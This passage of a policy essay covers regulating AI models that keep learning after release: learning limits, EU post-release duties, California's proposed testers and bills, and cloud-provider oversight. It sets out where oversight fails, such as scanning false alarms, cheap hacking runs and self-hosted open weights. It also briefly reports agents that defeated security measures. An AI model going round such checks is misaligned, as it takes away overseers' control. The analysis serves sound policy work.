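For a general-purpose model, the plan could set limits on learning instead of listing improvements. The developer would name the data the model may learn from, the parts that may change and the results that must hold after every update. The model might have to refuse at least 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a secret test and stay below a set score in hacking. An update that broke a limit would wait for a full assessment. This approach keeps the FDA's protocol but drops its description of expected changes. It gives weaker assurance than a device plan, because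 the limits cover only the dangers that someone thought of. But a regulator could use it when nobody can predict what a system will learn.

### Duties after release in Europe and California

The EU's Code of Practice already provides for some continuing oversight. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor models with systemic risk after release, using user feedback, incident reports and outside evaluators who get free access. They also agree to run lighter tests at points they fix in advance, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute. If further training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what a model can do, they must update its safety report. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

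Six months is twice as long as the longer of Patel's intervals, but the rule's wording is a larger problem. A signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new report must finish the new assessment before the change reaches users in the EU. It is unclear whether something the model learns from its users counts as a deliberate change, because the developer chose to let the model learn but did not choose what it learned. If it counts, every update that makes a material difference has to wait for an assessment; otherwise, the assessment can come after the update. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by automating its updates. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's duties.

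California may soon require more. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated security measures. An expert group then advised on recommendations that the Governor of California published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.

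The testers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning the evaluations itself, so that companies do not choose their own testers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

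A learning system needs independent tests during deployment, and having the state assign the testers would remove one reason for leniency. The effect of the tests will depend on how often the testers return and whether an update has to wait for their results. The recommendations are not law, but two acts that Newsom signed in September provide some of the structure needed to carry them out. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on 7 December that a proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

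### Oversight at the cloud provider

Rules for developers do not reach a small team that adapts an open-weight model, but the team may have to rent its chips from a cloud company. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways these companies could help with oversight. They could verify their customers' identities or look for unusual amounts of inference compute. They could also scan some activity for signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen, and keep the logs for inspection only when a very accurate classifier flags the activity.

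None of these methods is reliable alone. Critics say that identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Dangerous work may not use an unusual amount of compute, since even AISI's longer hacking runs cost little. Scanning produces too many false alarms. If one session in 10 million is an attempt to build a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand, the provider gets about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. If 1 per cent of those innocent sessions also show a spike in compute, examining only the flagged sessions with a spike reduces the number to about 100. Goemans and colleagues therefore think the methods are most promising in combination.

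Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference and found that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand cheating. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running its own models.

Cloud oversight is also better at detecting misuse than at detecting what a model learns. A provider may be able to tell that a customer retrains a model every night, but it has to read the data to know whether the model is learning bookkeeping or how to break into houses. Customers have good reasons to refuse that access. Some will use confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the provider can't read it even on its own machines. Inspectors intrude less if they put their own questions to the customer's private copy of the model, because the answers reflect what the copy has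 learned without revealing the files it learned from.

These methods can't reach people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, so before release the developer has to test what the model could become with further training. After release, society has to rely on defences against the harm itself. Goemans and colleagues give the example of screening by the companies that make synthetic DNA.

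### Whether to legislate now

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to fix a safety regime now because, he argues, nobody knows what AI will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model and then deploys it, so that checks in between can keep it from helping with cyberattacks. If the model updates every day from millions of sessions, there will be no distinct point between training and deployment, and a law that relies on one would lock in an outdated and perhaps counterproductive approach. If governments do want to evaluate providers, he would have them inspect every month or quarter.

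The history of the 10^26 threshold supports him, since three states have written into law what began as an interim figure.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" where early rules may entrench bad policy, while delay leaves society exposed to serious risks. They expect SB 53 to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Goemans and colleagues argue that if governments wait until oversight of individual models has demonstrably failed, they will have nothing ready to replace it.

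Patel's objection applies mainly to laws that depend on a single assessment at release. His alternative would also need legislation, to give inspectors access to the systems and the power to act on what they find. The FDA's plans and Article 43(4) show that lawmakers can provide for products that keep learning. A statute could require repeated testing and let an agency set and revise the tests, their intervals and the drift limits.

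Inspections should also not replace the test before release. Most models still have fixed weights, and a model can be dangerous on its first day. With quarterly inspections alone, a model could be in use for nearly three months before an outsider examined it.

Update logs are the easiest of these measures to require now. They do not depend on predicting how future systems will learn. If a legislature waited five years for better evidence without requiring logs, it would have no record of how much the systems had changed.
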